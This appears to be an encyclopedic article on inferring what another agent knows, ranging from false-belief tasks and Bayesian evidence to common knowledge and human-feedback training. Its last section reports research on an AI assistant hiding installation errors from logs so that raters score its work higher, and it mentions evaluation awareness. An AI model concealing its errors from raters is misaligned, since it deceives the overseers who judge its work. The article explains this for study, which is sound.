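# Inferring another agent's knowledge from its behaviour and communications

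## What it means to infer what someone else knows

Inferring what another agent knows means working out, from outward signs, how much a person, animal or machine understands about the world. People do this constantly. A teacher watches a pupil work through a sum and guesses which rule the pupil has missed. A driver checks which way a pedestrian is looking before deciding whether to brake. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026) tests whether large language models (AI systems that read and write text) can work out who knows what from a company's chat messages. Its starting example is a new employee who doesn't know which colleague to ask for help.

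In each of these cases, an observer wants to find out what an observed agent knows, and either of them may be a person or a machine. The agent's knowledge is a hidden state, because nobody can see, hear or feel what someone else knows. The psychologist Leslie (2000) called this difficulty the "fundamental problem" of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and to predict their behaviour accordingly. Leslie was asking how small children manage to learn about mental states at all, but an engineer whose software has to infer whether a pilot has noticed a warning light faces much the same problem.

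The observer can't see what an agent knows directly and has to infer it from actions, messages or telemetry. Actions include opening a drawer or taking a detour. Messages are whatever the agent says or writes, including answers to questions. Telemetry is data that instruments record automatically about the agent, such as gaze, position, clicks or heart rate. One event can supply more than one kind of evidence. For example, a typed reply is a message, and the eight-second delay before it is telemetry.

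A machine that assists people has to judge what they already know so that it can tell them what they lack. A machine that learns from people's judgements can go wrong if it misjudges what those people could see. People who assess machines also have to judge what a model knows, because a test result means something different if the model has recognised that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

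### Knowledge, belief, preference and ability

The best-known experiment in this area uses a short story. Sally puts a ball in a basket and goes away. While she is out, Anne moves the ball to a box. Sally comes back and wants her ball. Participants then have to say where she will look.

Sally will look for the ball in the basket, because she did not see it being moved. To answer correctly, a child has to consider where Sally thinks the ball is, rather than where it is. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used this false-belief task to test whether autistic children have particular trouble attributing beliefs to others, with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome for comparison. They adapted the task from a puppet play by the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner.

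In the Sally-Anne test, the child infers what Sally believes, and the psychologist infers what the child understands about Sally. A child who answers wrongly may have misunderstood beliefs or may simply have found the story hard to follow. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990 to separate these explanations. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in the basket, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. Like Sally's belief, the photograph is out of date, but it is not a thought. A child who fails with Sally and passes with the photograph has trouble with beliefs in particular.

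The test gives Sally a false belief so that where she thinks the ball is differs from where it actually is. If Anne had left the ball alone, a child could say "in the basket" just by reporting its location, without considering Sally's belief. *Knowledge before Belief*, by Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, traces the method's popularity to a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Several philosophers replied that the convincing evidence would be a chimpanzee that represented somebody's false belief.

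The story also helps to separate four things that are easy to run together:

- **Belief** is what Sally takes to be so. She believes the ball is in the basket throughout, and by the end she is wrong.
- **Knowledge** has to be true. Sally knew where the ball was when she left, and she stopped knowing when Anne moved it, although nothing about Sally herself had changed.
- **Preference** is what she wants. If Sally walks to the basket, an observer can conclude that she thinks the ball is there only by assuming that she wants the ball. She might have left a book in the basket too.
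- **Ability** is what she can do. Had Sally watched the move through a window and then found the box too heavy to open, she might have stood there doing nothing, and looked ignorant.

Preference causes the most trouble in practice, because an action usually reflects both a belief and a goal. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a puzzle game in which a player unlocks doors to reach one of several gems, using keys that are sometimes hidden in closed boxes. The player picks up a red key, which only one gem requires, so the observer has a good idea of the goal. Reaching that gem also takes a blue key. When the player then walks past box 1, the observer can conclude that the player does not believe it contains a blue key. If the player had not picked up the red key, walking past box 1 would have been much weaker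 evidence of the player's beliefs, since a player seeking another gem might not have needed any key from that box. Inferring the beliefs and goals that would make an agent's actions sensible is called inverse planning.

### Being right without knowing

A true belief is not always knowledge. Phillips and his co-authors describe John, who believes there is a house key in his pocket. The key he has in mind fell out as soon as he put it in, but another house key, which he has forgotten, is in the jacket's other pocket. John's belief is true, but it seems wrong to say that he knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional philosophical analysis, which requires a belief to be justified as well as true. This excludes the man who feels sure a coin will land tails and happens to be right, but it doesn't exclude John, who had a good reason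 for his belief. Edmund Gettier made cases of this sort famous in 1963, and philosophers have not since agreed on how to repair the analysis, though they mostly agree that knowledge excludes this kind of luck.

An observer can rarely tell from behaviour whether someone's belief is true only by luck. Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, points out that someone who knows that a thing is in a drawer and someone who merely has a true belief about it will reach for the same drawer, so watching the reach doesn't distinguish them. Varying the circumstances sometimes reveals the difference. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. John fails this condition because he would walk up to his front door just as confidently without the forgotten key. An experimenter can check this by changing the circumstances,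 but an observer with a single recorded action cannot.

Often the reasons behind a correct answer don't matter. If a teacher asks how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the number who write "Vienna" seems a fair answer. Some philosophers therefore recognise a looser sense of "know" that requires only being right, and most practical tests measure something close to it. But knowing something in this sense is a poor guide to whether the same person will be right next time, which is usually what a tutor or a safety engineer wants to find out.

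The story of Sally and Anne is also a special case because the child always knows where the ball is, and so knows more than the observed agent. In ordinary life the observer often knows less. As Phillips and colleagues note, you can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper without knowing where yourself, and you can then find out by following her. They think attributing knowledge is mainly for learning from others in this way, and they argue that it is a more basic capacity than attributing belief, partly because non-human primates seem to attribute knowledge but not belief. Nagel agrees that attributing knowledge is more basic, and adds that an observer who recognises that someone knows something can update her own picture of the world directly. A visitor who mistakes a painted donkey for a zebra, in a cage where a real zebra is hiding, will also tell you correctly that the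 cage has a zebra in it, but the visitor's state of mind is not of a kind that guarantees this is true.

The claim about primates is in dispute. *Knowledge before belief in non‐human primates* (2026) re-examines the same evidence and finds it more consistent with apes and monkeys attributing beliefs than with their not doing so. The point about Suzy does not depend on that dispute. An observer who knows less than the observed agent cannot check the agent's belief against the facts, so the observer has to judge from other signs whether the agent is in a position to know.

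### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating an estimate in light of evidence. In an invented example, an operator in a chemical plant receives an alert that a valve is closed, so she will have to send the flow down another line. An observer, which might be a supervisor or a piece of software, estimates the probability that she has understood the alert. Before she replies, the estimate is 0.5.

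She replies "OK". Suppose operators who have understood such an alert reply "OK" with probability 0.9, and operators who have not understood it do so with probability 0.6, since people acknowledge messages out of habit. The rule is to take the probability that she understood and sent this reply, and divide it by the total probability of the reply:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

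The estimate has gone from 0.5 to 0.6, which is not much for a reply that looks like confirmation.

Suppose the alert had ended with the question "Which line will you use instead?" An operator who understood the alert would name the right line with probability 0.5, since she may be busy or answer only "on it", and one who did not understand would guess it with probability 0.05. If she names the right line, the estimated probability that she understood becomes 0.25 / 0.275, or about 0.91.

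| What the observer sees | Probability if she understood | Probability if she did not | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She replies "OK" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| She does not reply "OK" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| She names the right line | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.91 |
| She does not name the right line | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

An operator who has understood is more likely to reply "OK" than to give the other reply (0.9 against 0.5), but "OK" is still far weaker evidence of understanding. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reply if the operator has understood divided by its probability if they have not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) states that the odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If operators who had missed the point also said "OK" nine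 times in ten, the ratio would be 1 and the reply would not be evidence of understanding.

The table also implies that a missing "OK" moves the estimate three times as far as an "OK" does, because operators who have understood nearly always send one. For the question about the line, however, a good answer moves the estimate more than the lack of one.

The conclusion depends on the starting estimate. If only one operator in ten understands alerts of this kind, naming the right line raises the estimate from 0.1 to only about 0.53. Repeated evidence should raise the estimate further only if each piece adds information. Two independent "OK"s would raise it from 0.5 to about 0.69, but an operator who sends them by reflex will send the second whenever she sends the first, so the observer should stay at the 0.6 reached after the first.

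The calculation also does not establish knowledge in the strict sense. If the alert was mistaken and the valve is open, an operator who understood the alert will still name the alternative line, even though her belief about the valve is false.

### Finding out what the agent really knew

The weak point of the example is the 0.6, the probability that an operator who has not understood will still say "OK". Estimating it requires a way to identify operators who have not understood without relying on their replies. Any study of this kind needs a ground truth, which is what the study treats as the right answer about what the observed agent knows. There are four common ways to get one, and each can go wrong in a different way.

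An experimenter can control what the agent sees. In the Sally and Anne task, Sally is out of the room when the object is moved, so she cannot have seen the move. If the agent is fictional or simulated, the experimenter can also decide in advance what it knows. Ying and colleagues, for example, stipulate that the player in their game knows where every key is. With real people, access to a fact is only a proxy for knowing it, because someone can look straight at a moved ball and fail to notice the change, or notice it and then forget.

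Testing the agent is more direct. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combines 14 systematic reviews, covering at least 477 studies, of how researchers measure an operator's grasp of what is going on in a task such as flying or surgery. It identifies 38 tools and sorts them into self-ratings, ratings by an observer, probe questions and physiological measures. Probe questions had the most extensive evidence of validity, especially a technique that pauses the task and asks the operator about the situation, though the reviews also raised concerns about how usable it is. The great advantage of probe questions is that they have right and wrong answers, but an operator can guess correctly, and a question can draw her attention to something she had missed. Observer ratings are a doubtful ground truth because the rater is making the same inference that the study is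 meant to check.

Asking the agent to rate its own knowledge takes little effort and works even for subjects that have no exam. Watanabe and Ishimaru compared the language models' estimates with 27 people's ratings of their own understanding. A close match would show that a model can predict how people rate themselves, but not necessarily what they know. The philosopher Colin Radford imagined a man called Albert who is quizzed on English history. Albert thinks he has no idea when Queen Elizabeth died, but he correctly answers 1603 and gets many of the other questions right, so he evidently learned the dates at some point. Albert would rate himself as ignorant, so an observer who correctly inferred that he knew his history would be marked wrong.

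Finally, researchers can measure the agent's internals. With a language model, they can record its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and train a simple classifier (a linear probe) to detect whether the model has registered some fact. The nearest equivalents for people are brain recordings and eye-tracking. Moens and colleagues class these as indirect because they measure a process that leads to awareness, such as eye movement, and awareness itself must be inferred. In both cases the raw measurements come without labels, so somebody has to supply examples in which the agent did and did not know the fact, usually by staging situations or testing the agent. Any mistakes in those examples carry over into the measurement. However, a trained probe can give a reading even when the agent says nothing or has a reason to give a misleading answer.

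## What acts and messages can settle in principle

All four kinds of ground truth take effort to collect, so it matters how much an observer could learn without them. Even an observer who could watch an agent for as long as she liked, offer it any choice and read every message it sent could not determine some facts about its mind. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have each found that an agent's beliefs are often not identifiable from what it does or says unless the observer adds assumptions.

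### Choices mix beliefs with values

Mira and Jonas are each deciding whether to rent an umbrella. Mira thinks the chance of rain is 0.3, and a soaking would be as bad for her as losing £10. Jonas thinks the chance is 0.6, but he minds a soaking only as much as losing £5. For each of them, going without an umbrella is therefore as bad, on average, as losing £3 (0.3 × 10 = 0.6 × 5 = 3). Both will rent if the fee is below £3 and go without if it is above. An observer would see the same choices from both at every possible fee, although Jonas thinks rain is twice as likely as Mira does.

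The obvious remedy is a side bet that has nothing to do with getting wet. If a ticket pays £1 if it rains, Mira should pay up to 30p for it and Jonas up to 60p. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring beliefs through bets like this, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the idea a general foundation. Under his representation theorem, anyone whose preferences among acts meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if she had probabilities for events and utilities for outcomes, and always took the act with the highest expected utility. Only one set of probabilities fits her choices, provided that a given prize is worth the same to her whatever happens.

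That proviso can fail. Suppose Jonas spends wet days at home with little to buy, so that a pound is worth three and a half times as much to him on a dry day as on a wet one. The ticket pays out on wet days, when he has less use for the money, so he will now pay only 30p for it. The table scales his utilities so that a pound is worth 1 to him on average.

| | Mira | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
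| Value of a pound on a wet day | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of a pound on a dry day | 1 | 1.75 |
| Loss from a soaking | 10 | 5 |
| Most they will pay for the umbrella | £3 | £3 |
| Most they will pay for the ticket | 30p | 30p |

No other bet on the weather will separate them either. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the short proof. If we replace the true probabilities with any others that do not rule out a possible state of the world, and multiply the utilities in each state by the old probability divided by the new one, the changes cancel and every act keeps its expected utility. For Jonas, the multipliers are 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 on wet days and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 on dry ones. Economists call utilities of this kind state-dependent.

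Jonas satisfies Savage's conditions. They require, roughly, that he rank prizes in the same order in every state, and he prefers more money to less in any weather. But checking them can't show whether an extra pound matters as much to him on a wet day as on a dry one. Someone applying the theorem would therefore credit him with a 0.3 probability of rain, which is Mira's belief. Tsakas recounts that Savage admitted in a letter to the game theorist Robert Aumann that this difficulty was serious, and said he would put up with it for want of a better solution.

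Tsakas adapts a higher-stakes example from those letters. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness and may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were worth the same to her either way, her indifference would mean that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But money would be much less use to her if they couldn't enjoy it together, so she might be quite pessimistic about his recovery and still think the insurance only just worth its price.

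Tsakas's solution is to bet on something else. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial in which half the patients get a placebo, and nobody tells the wife which he has received. She can bet on whether he got the drug, with the bet standing only if he recovers, and make a separate bet that stands only if he does not. Within each bet his health is fixed, so the value of money is fixed too, and her odds show what she believes. Say she puts the chance that he had the drug at 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he stays paralysed. She also knows that the overall chance is 0.5. Writing r for her probability that he recovers:

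0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.25

That figure includes the possible benefit of the drug. Tsakas uses the placebo cases to find what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial. She gives a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to his getting the placebo and recovering. Dividing this by the 0.5 probability that he got the placebo gives 0.1, so she thought he had a 10% chance of recovering, whereas the insurance seemed to show 90%. For both to be right, money must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

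The side bet replaces one assumption with several that are easier to accept. The wife must not care which pill he took once she knows how he is, which would be false if the drug had nasty side effects. She must also believe that he had an even chance of getting the drug and that a placebo has no effect. Her choices can sometimes contradict these assumptions but can never confirm them. She must think the drug does have an effect, because otherwise the equation has no unique solution. The method is also sensitive to small errors. If she had said 0.45 instead of 0.4, the answer would have been about 6% instead of 10%.

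An insurer who only wants to predict which policies she will buy can ignore this, because every combination of belief and utility that fits her choices gives the same prediction. But the differences between those combinations matter to anyone who wants to know what she believes, or to predict a different kind of decision, such as whether she will book a holiday for next summer.

### Known goals and unfamiliar situations

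Watching a long series of decisions doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring people's preferences and beliefs from their decisions over time. An agent's behaviour is described by the probability of each action in each situation. With ten situations and three actions, that gives 20 independent numbers, too few to determine the more than 300 that describe the agent's rewards and its beliefs about what each action leads to. A related ambiguity affects systems that learn from human feedback and models of what a pupil has mastered.

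One solution is to study people whose goals are obvious. Rawat and Rust cite work that infers professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could assume that a server wants to win, and they gave the beliefs a fairly simple mathematical form. Economists more often make an assumption about beliefs instead, called "rational expectations", which is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This is reasonable for estimating preferences, but it can't help an observer find out how much people know, because it presupposes the answer.

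Even when we know an agent's goal, its behaviour may not reveal all its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments. We know its goal, and it has learned exactly how often each treatment works and how the results vary with blood pressure. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper gives two causal models of the illness that imply identical results for the original patients but different results for the new ones. In one model, treatment A would work for 20% of the new patients and treatment B for 80%. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. The system may have learned either model, so its past choices cannot show which treatment it believes is better for the new patients.

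The record still limits how far apart the system can rate the two treatments. In other cases, an observer can rule out a choice altogether because some alternative is better under every model that fits the record. According to Bellot and colleagues' formula, an observer is more likely to be able to rule out a choice when the new circumstances were already common in the old data.

The observer can learn more by changing the agent's circumstances and watching how it responds. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent that has a known goal and performs near-optimally under every local change to its environment. An observer can use the agent's adaptations to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to the goal, and the error shrinks to zero as the agent's performance approaches the optimum. The theorem relies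 heavily on the agent's competence. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if the agent is not guaranteed to be competent at a set of goals, an observer can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would look competent.

### When the agent may also reason badly

People are often not competent in this sense. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about someone whose rationality is unknown. They divide a person into a reward and a planner. The reward is a function that scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and includes the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann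 give the observer the whole policy, so further watching would teach her nothing, and ask whether she can infer the planner and the reward from it.

She can't, because any reward at all is compatible with the policy. For each one, there is some planner that would turn it into the behaviour she has seen. Some of the combinations that fit are absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.
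- The person wants to do exactly what they do in every situation, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to do anything except what they do, and always picks the action they want least.

The true combination of goal and competence also has an opposite that would produce the same behaviour. A woman who wants to be healthy and is fairly good at looking after herself would behave identically to one who wants to be ill and is bad at making herself ill in just the corresponding way.

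A preference for simple explanations does not exclude these. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any planner and reward that fit the policy can be used to generate it, so the shortest program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each absurd explanation consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, such as "score 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else", so it is among the simplest available. The mirror image is about as simple as the true explanation, because it only adds a minus sign to the planner and the reward.

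Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that a true account must include the strength of every bias, that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to separate goals from errors. These reasons are not conclusive. People's behaviour comes from their goals and reasoning, so the shortest program that generates it might use both. In that case the absurd explanations would be slightly longer than the true one. But a difference of a few lines of code is a weak reason to prefer one account of a person to its opposite, and it could disappear in another programming language.

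The theorem is about preferences, but it applies to knowledge too. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs and forgetfulness among the ways in which human planning falls short, so whatever a person doesn't know is part of the planner. In their poker example, the same action fits opposite beliefs and opposite goals. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely holding could beat, but Bob is betting as if he has that holding. Alice calls. Perhaps she has worked out the odds from the cards, believes she will win and wants the money. Or perhaps she has judged from Bob's confidence that she will lose, and wants to flatter him by letting him win.

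Even an observer who knows what a person wants cannot always tell ignorance from other defects. Suppose a warehouse worker takes the long way to a shelf every morning, and we know he wants to get there quickly. He may not know about the short cut, or he may know about it and follow the old route from habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's scheme counts both ignorance and habit as part of the planner, and on an ordinary morning both lead him to take the same route. The worker's manager could put up a sign pointing out the short cut and see whether he changes his route. If he does, ignorance is the better explanation, provided the sign informed him and he did not, for instance, take it as an order.

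### What modest assumptions restore

The manager's assumption is modest. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, and they hope that a few minimal ones would be enough for a machine to infer the rest. In the gem game that Ying and colleagues used, for example, the observer assumed that the player wanted one of a few gems and took sensible steps towards it, which excluded explanations such as the player simply enjoying walking past boxes.

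Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, show how much an observer can gain from such assumptions. Their agent moves through a simulated T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom of the T indicates which arm holds the reward, so the agent has to look at the object, remember it and walk to the matching arm. At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a fixed probability of being erased. The agent otherwise plans well, and it takes its own forgetfulness into account.

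Different rates of forgetting produce recognisably different behaviour. An agent with perfect memory glances at the object and goes straight to the right arm. An agent with a 40% chance of losing each sighting at every step stays to collect several. At 70%, it sometimes sets off, forgets and goes back to look again. An agent that forgets everything immediately guesses without looking. The trip back to the room is good evidence that the agent no longer knows what it saw, though it would look irrational to an observer who assumed perfect memory.

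The observer in this study is a program that is given the layout of the maze, the goal and the way memories fade, but not the rate. It keeps a range of guesses at the rate, with a set of simulated memories for each. After every move, it updates the simulated memories, calculates what an agent with each of them would believe and do, and gives more weight to the guesses that made the actual move likely. In the example that Zhu and colleagues plot, 0.4 and 0.6 both remained plausible for a while before the program settled on 0.4, the correct rate. Across all the rates they tested, the error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps, and after 100 steps it averaged less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

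Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant on these estimates. It mostly left agents alone if they had good memories. It reminded moderately forgetful agents of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go, because those agents would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

These results show that the rate of forgetting can be recovered when the observer's assumptions are true. In this experiment they were true by construction, because the agents were simulations built on the same model of memory that the observer used. A real person might go back to the room out of anxiety or to double-check, and the program would count either as forgetting. The method also estimates what the agent believed at each moment, but the accuracy figures cover only the rate of forgetting.

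### Knowledge as what the evidence rules out

Another approach is to set goals aside and consider what information has reached the agent. Halpern and Moses (1990) developed this approach for networks of computers in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Each machine in such a network can act only on its own local information. At most, this consists of its starting state, every message it has sent or received, and the time if it has a clock. The machine cannot distinguish two situations if its local information is the same in both. It knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation that it cannot distinguish from the actual one.

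The story of Sally and Anne fits this definition well. Sally has the same information whether or not Anne moves the ball while Sally is out, so she does not know whether it is in the box or the basket. The definition also explains why a computer that receives an acknowledgement knows that its message arrived, because the system allows no acknowledgement without a delivery. If a fault or an attacker could produce a false acknowledgement, the computer could no longer know from an acknowledgement that its message had arrived.

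On this definition an agent can't know anything false, because the actual situation is always among those it considers possible. An agent also knows everything that follows from its information, even if it hasn't worked it out or isn't aware of it. By this standard, anyone who sees a very large number knows its prime factors. Halpern and Moses accept this and point out that other definitions suit other purposes. When the definition uses an agent's complete history, it is best treated as an upper limit on what the agent could have worked out. It can therefore establish that an agent doesn't know something, but not that a real person does.

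Messages can reveal knowledge indirectly, as a puzzle in the same paper shows. Two children, Nora and Ben, both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Nora reasons that if her forehead were clean, Ben would have seen no mud and realised that he was the muddy one. When the father asks again, she says yes, and so does Ben. Each has learned from the other's admission of ignorance, but only because each can rely on the other to reason well and answer truthfully.

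The puzzle has no solution without the father's announcement, even though both children could already see mud. Nora knew that somebody was muddy, but for all she knew her own forehead was clean, in which case Ben could see no mud. The announcement made it common knowledge that somebody was muddy, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

### Why acknowledgements never finish the job

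Common knowledge is much harder to achieve by sending messages. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals camp on separate hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. Neither will attack unless certain that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows it, so B sends an acknowledgement. This also arrives, but B can't tell that it has, so for all he knows, A is still in doubt and won't attack. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that message had arrived. Each delivery adds one more layer of "A knows that B knows", and common knowledge requires infinitely many layers.

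Halpern and Moses prove that no number of delivered messages is enough for the generals to attack if their plan must guarantee that neither attacks alone. Suppose some plan works after a certain number of deliveries, and take the smallest such number. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it is lost. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. That leaves only zero, and with no messages B has never heard of the plan. Under any plan with this guarantee, therefore, neither general ever attacks, even when every messenger gets through.

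They also prove, more generally, that where messages can always be lost, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages. If everyone can see the same clock, it can become common knowledge that it is five o'clock. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates a consequence that matters more to an observer of communications: in such a system, it can never be common knowledge that a message has been delivered.

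This limit applies only to common knowledge. A single genuine acknowledgement is enough for A to know that B has the message, and most joint activities need no more than a few layers of knowledge about what the other knows. People who arrange to meet for lunch, for example, accept a small risk that the other person won't come. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker forms of common knowledge that real systems can reach, such as a guarantee that everyone will know a fact within a certain time.

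### From delivery to belief

Most observers of human communication are less certain about what happens after a message arrives than about whether it arrives. The histories in Halpern and Moses's model record which messages an agent has sent and received, and a computer that has received a message can use it. A person also has to read, understand and believe the message. The operator in the chemical plant, who received an alert that a valve was closed, could have failed to do any of these.

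| Stage | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The control system's log | The network lost the alert |
| Received | An automatic acknowledgement from her console | She was away from the desk |
| Read | A record that someone opened the alert | She skimmed it, or a colleague opened it |
| Understood | She names the line she would use instead | She thinks the sensor is faulty |
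| Believed | She redirects the flow when nobody has told her to | She had another reason to redirect it |

Small losses at each stage add up. If each of the four stages after sending succeeds 95% of the time, given that the previous one did, the recipient will believe the alert about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

Evidence that the operator reached a later stage is also evidence that she reached the earlier ones, but not vice versa. If she can answer a question that only this alert would have enabled her to answer, she must have received and read it, so the observer does not need a separate receipt. A missing receipt is weak evidence of ignorance, because a colleague may have told her about the valve. A wrong answer shows that something failed, but not whether she missed the alert, misread it or did not trust it.

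Belief differs from the other stages because it raises the same problem as the umbrella example. The observer must know what the operator stands to lose by being wrong before concluding, from her redirecting the flow, that she thinks the valve is probably closed. If redirecting has almost no downside and a burst pipe would be a disaster, she may redirect the flow even if she thinks the alert is almost certainly false.

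### Solving for meaning and belief together

An observer who relies on what an agent says she believes needs to know what the agent means by her words. In a 1973 essay, the philosopher Donald Davidson considered an extreme case of this problem, which he called radical interpretation. An interpreter arrives among people whose language she does not know, with no dictionary or translator. She can find out which sentences a speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances. A speaker accepts a sentence because of both what it means and what he believes, so the interpreter has one piece of evidence and two unknowns. Knowing either the meanings or the beliefs would let her work out the other. Davidson compared this with the problem of separating belief from preference in people's choices.

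Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is, by her own standards, mostly consistent and mostly right about the things around him, and she chooses the meanings that make him so. If he says a certain sentence when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry, she takes it to mean that it is raining, rather than supposing that he is wrong about the weather every time. Davidson thought interpretation required this assumption, because if she allowed that most of the speaker's beliefs could be false, she would have no way to work out what any of them were about.

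The same problem comes up between people who share a language. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. Your companion may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or he may have seen it clearly and use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and the boat is close, Davidson thinks the difference in vocabulary is more likely.

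Charity makes it harder for an observer to find out what someone doesn't know. If she explains every odd remark as an unusual use of words, she will never discover a mistake. She also judges the speaker by her own beliefs, so when a specialist says something true that she thinks is false, she may reinterpret the words instead of learning from them. In the boat example, she can ask your companion where the smaller mast is. His answer will need interpreting too, but it would mislead her only if he used several words oddly in ways that fitted together.

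## Training on human judgements when the humans see only part

An AI system that learns from people's approval needs some idea of what they believe to tell what they are approving of, much as Davidson's interpreter needs some idea of what a speaker believes to tell what his words mean. In a 2017 experiment, people taught a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by watching videos of its attempts and giving feedback. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it was holding the ball and approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that a system that knows what the viewers believed can still learn from such feedback. It can conclude that they want the ball grasped, rather than a hand in front of it.

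The robot hand was an early case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies now use to train chatbots. Raters choose which of two examples of a system's behaviour they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each example a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. They then train the system to behave in ways that score highly. If the raters see everything that happened, and make mistakes only in a known, random way, enough comparisons determine the value of every example, up to a constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the method would learn the right thing.

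### Scoring what the rater cannot see

In practice, raters often see only part of what a system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees an observation o, such as a log file. She has a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each possible run s that could lie behind the log. G(s) is how much a run is really worth to her. She scores the log by its expected value under her belief:

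score(o) = sum over all runs s of B(s | o) × G(s)

Their main example is an AI assistant that installs software and can stop error messages from appearing in the log. Suppose a clean run is worth 10 to the user and a run with hidden errors is worth 0. A run with visible errors is worth 4, because the user can start fixing them. When the rater sees a log without errors, she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the run was clean, so she gives the log a score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

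| What happened | What the rater sees | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | No errors | 10 | 9 |
| Errors, hidden | No errors | 0 | 9 |
| Errors, left visible | Errors | 4 | 4 |

Lang and colleagues assume that the rater prefers one log to another with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference between their scores and β measures how consistently she chooses. With β = 1, she would prefer the log that hides errors to the honest one 99.3% of the time. Ordinary RLHF treats that preference as a judgement of the run itself, so it teaches the assistant to hide errors.

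Suppose half of all installations go wrong whatever the assistant does. If the assistant leaves the errors visible, its work is worth 7 on average and scores 6.5. Hiding them lowers the average worth to 5 but raises the score to 9.

The rater could avoid this if she knew that the assistant hid its errors. She would then see a 0.5 chance that the work behind an error-free log was also error-free, and score it 5, which is what the assistant's work is worth on average. Lang and colleagues show that scores are right on average whenever the rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about it, but they call this case unrealistic.

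### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

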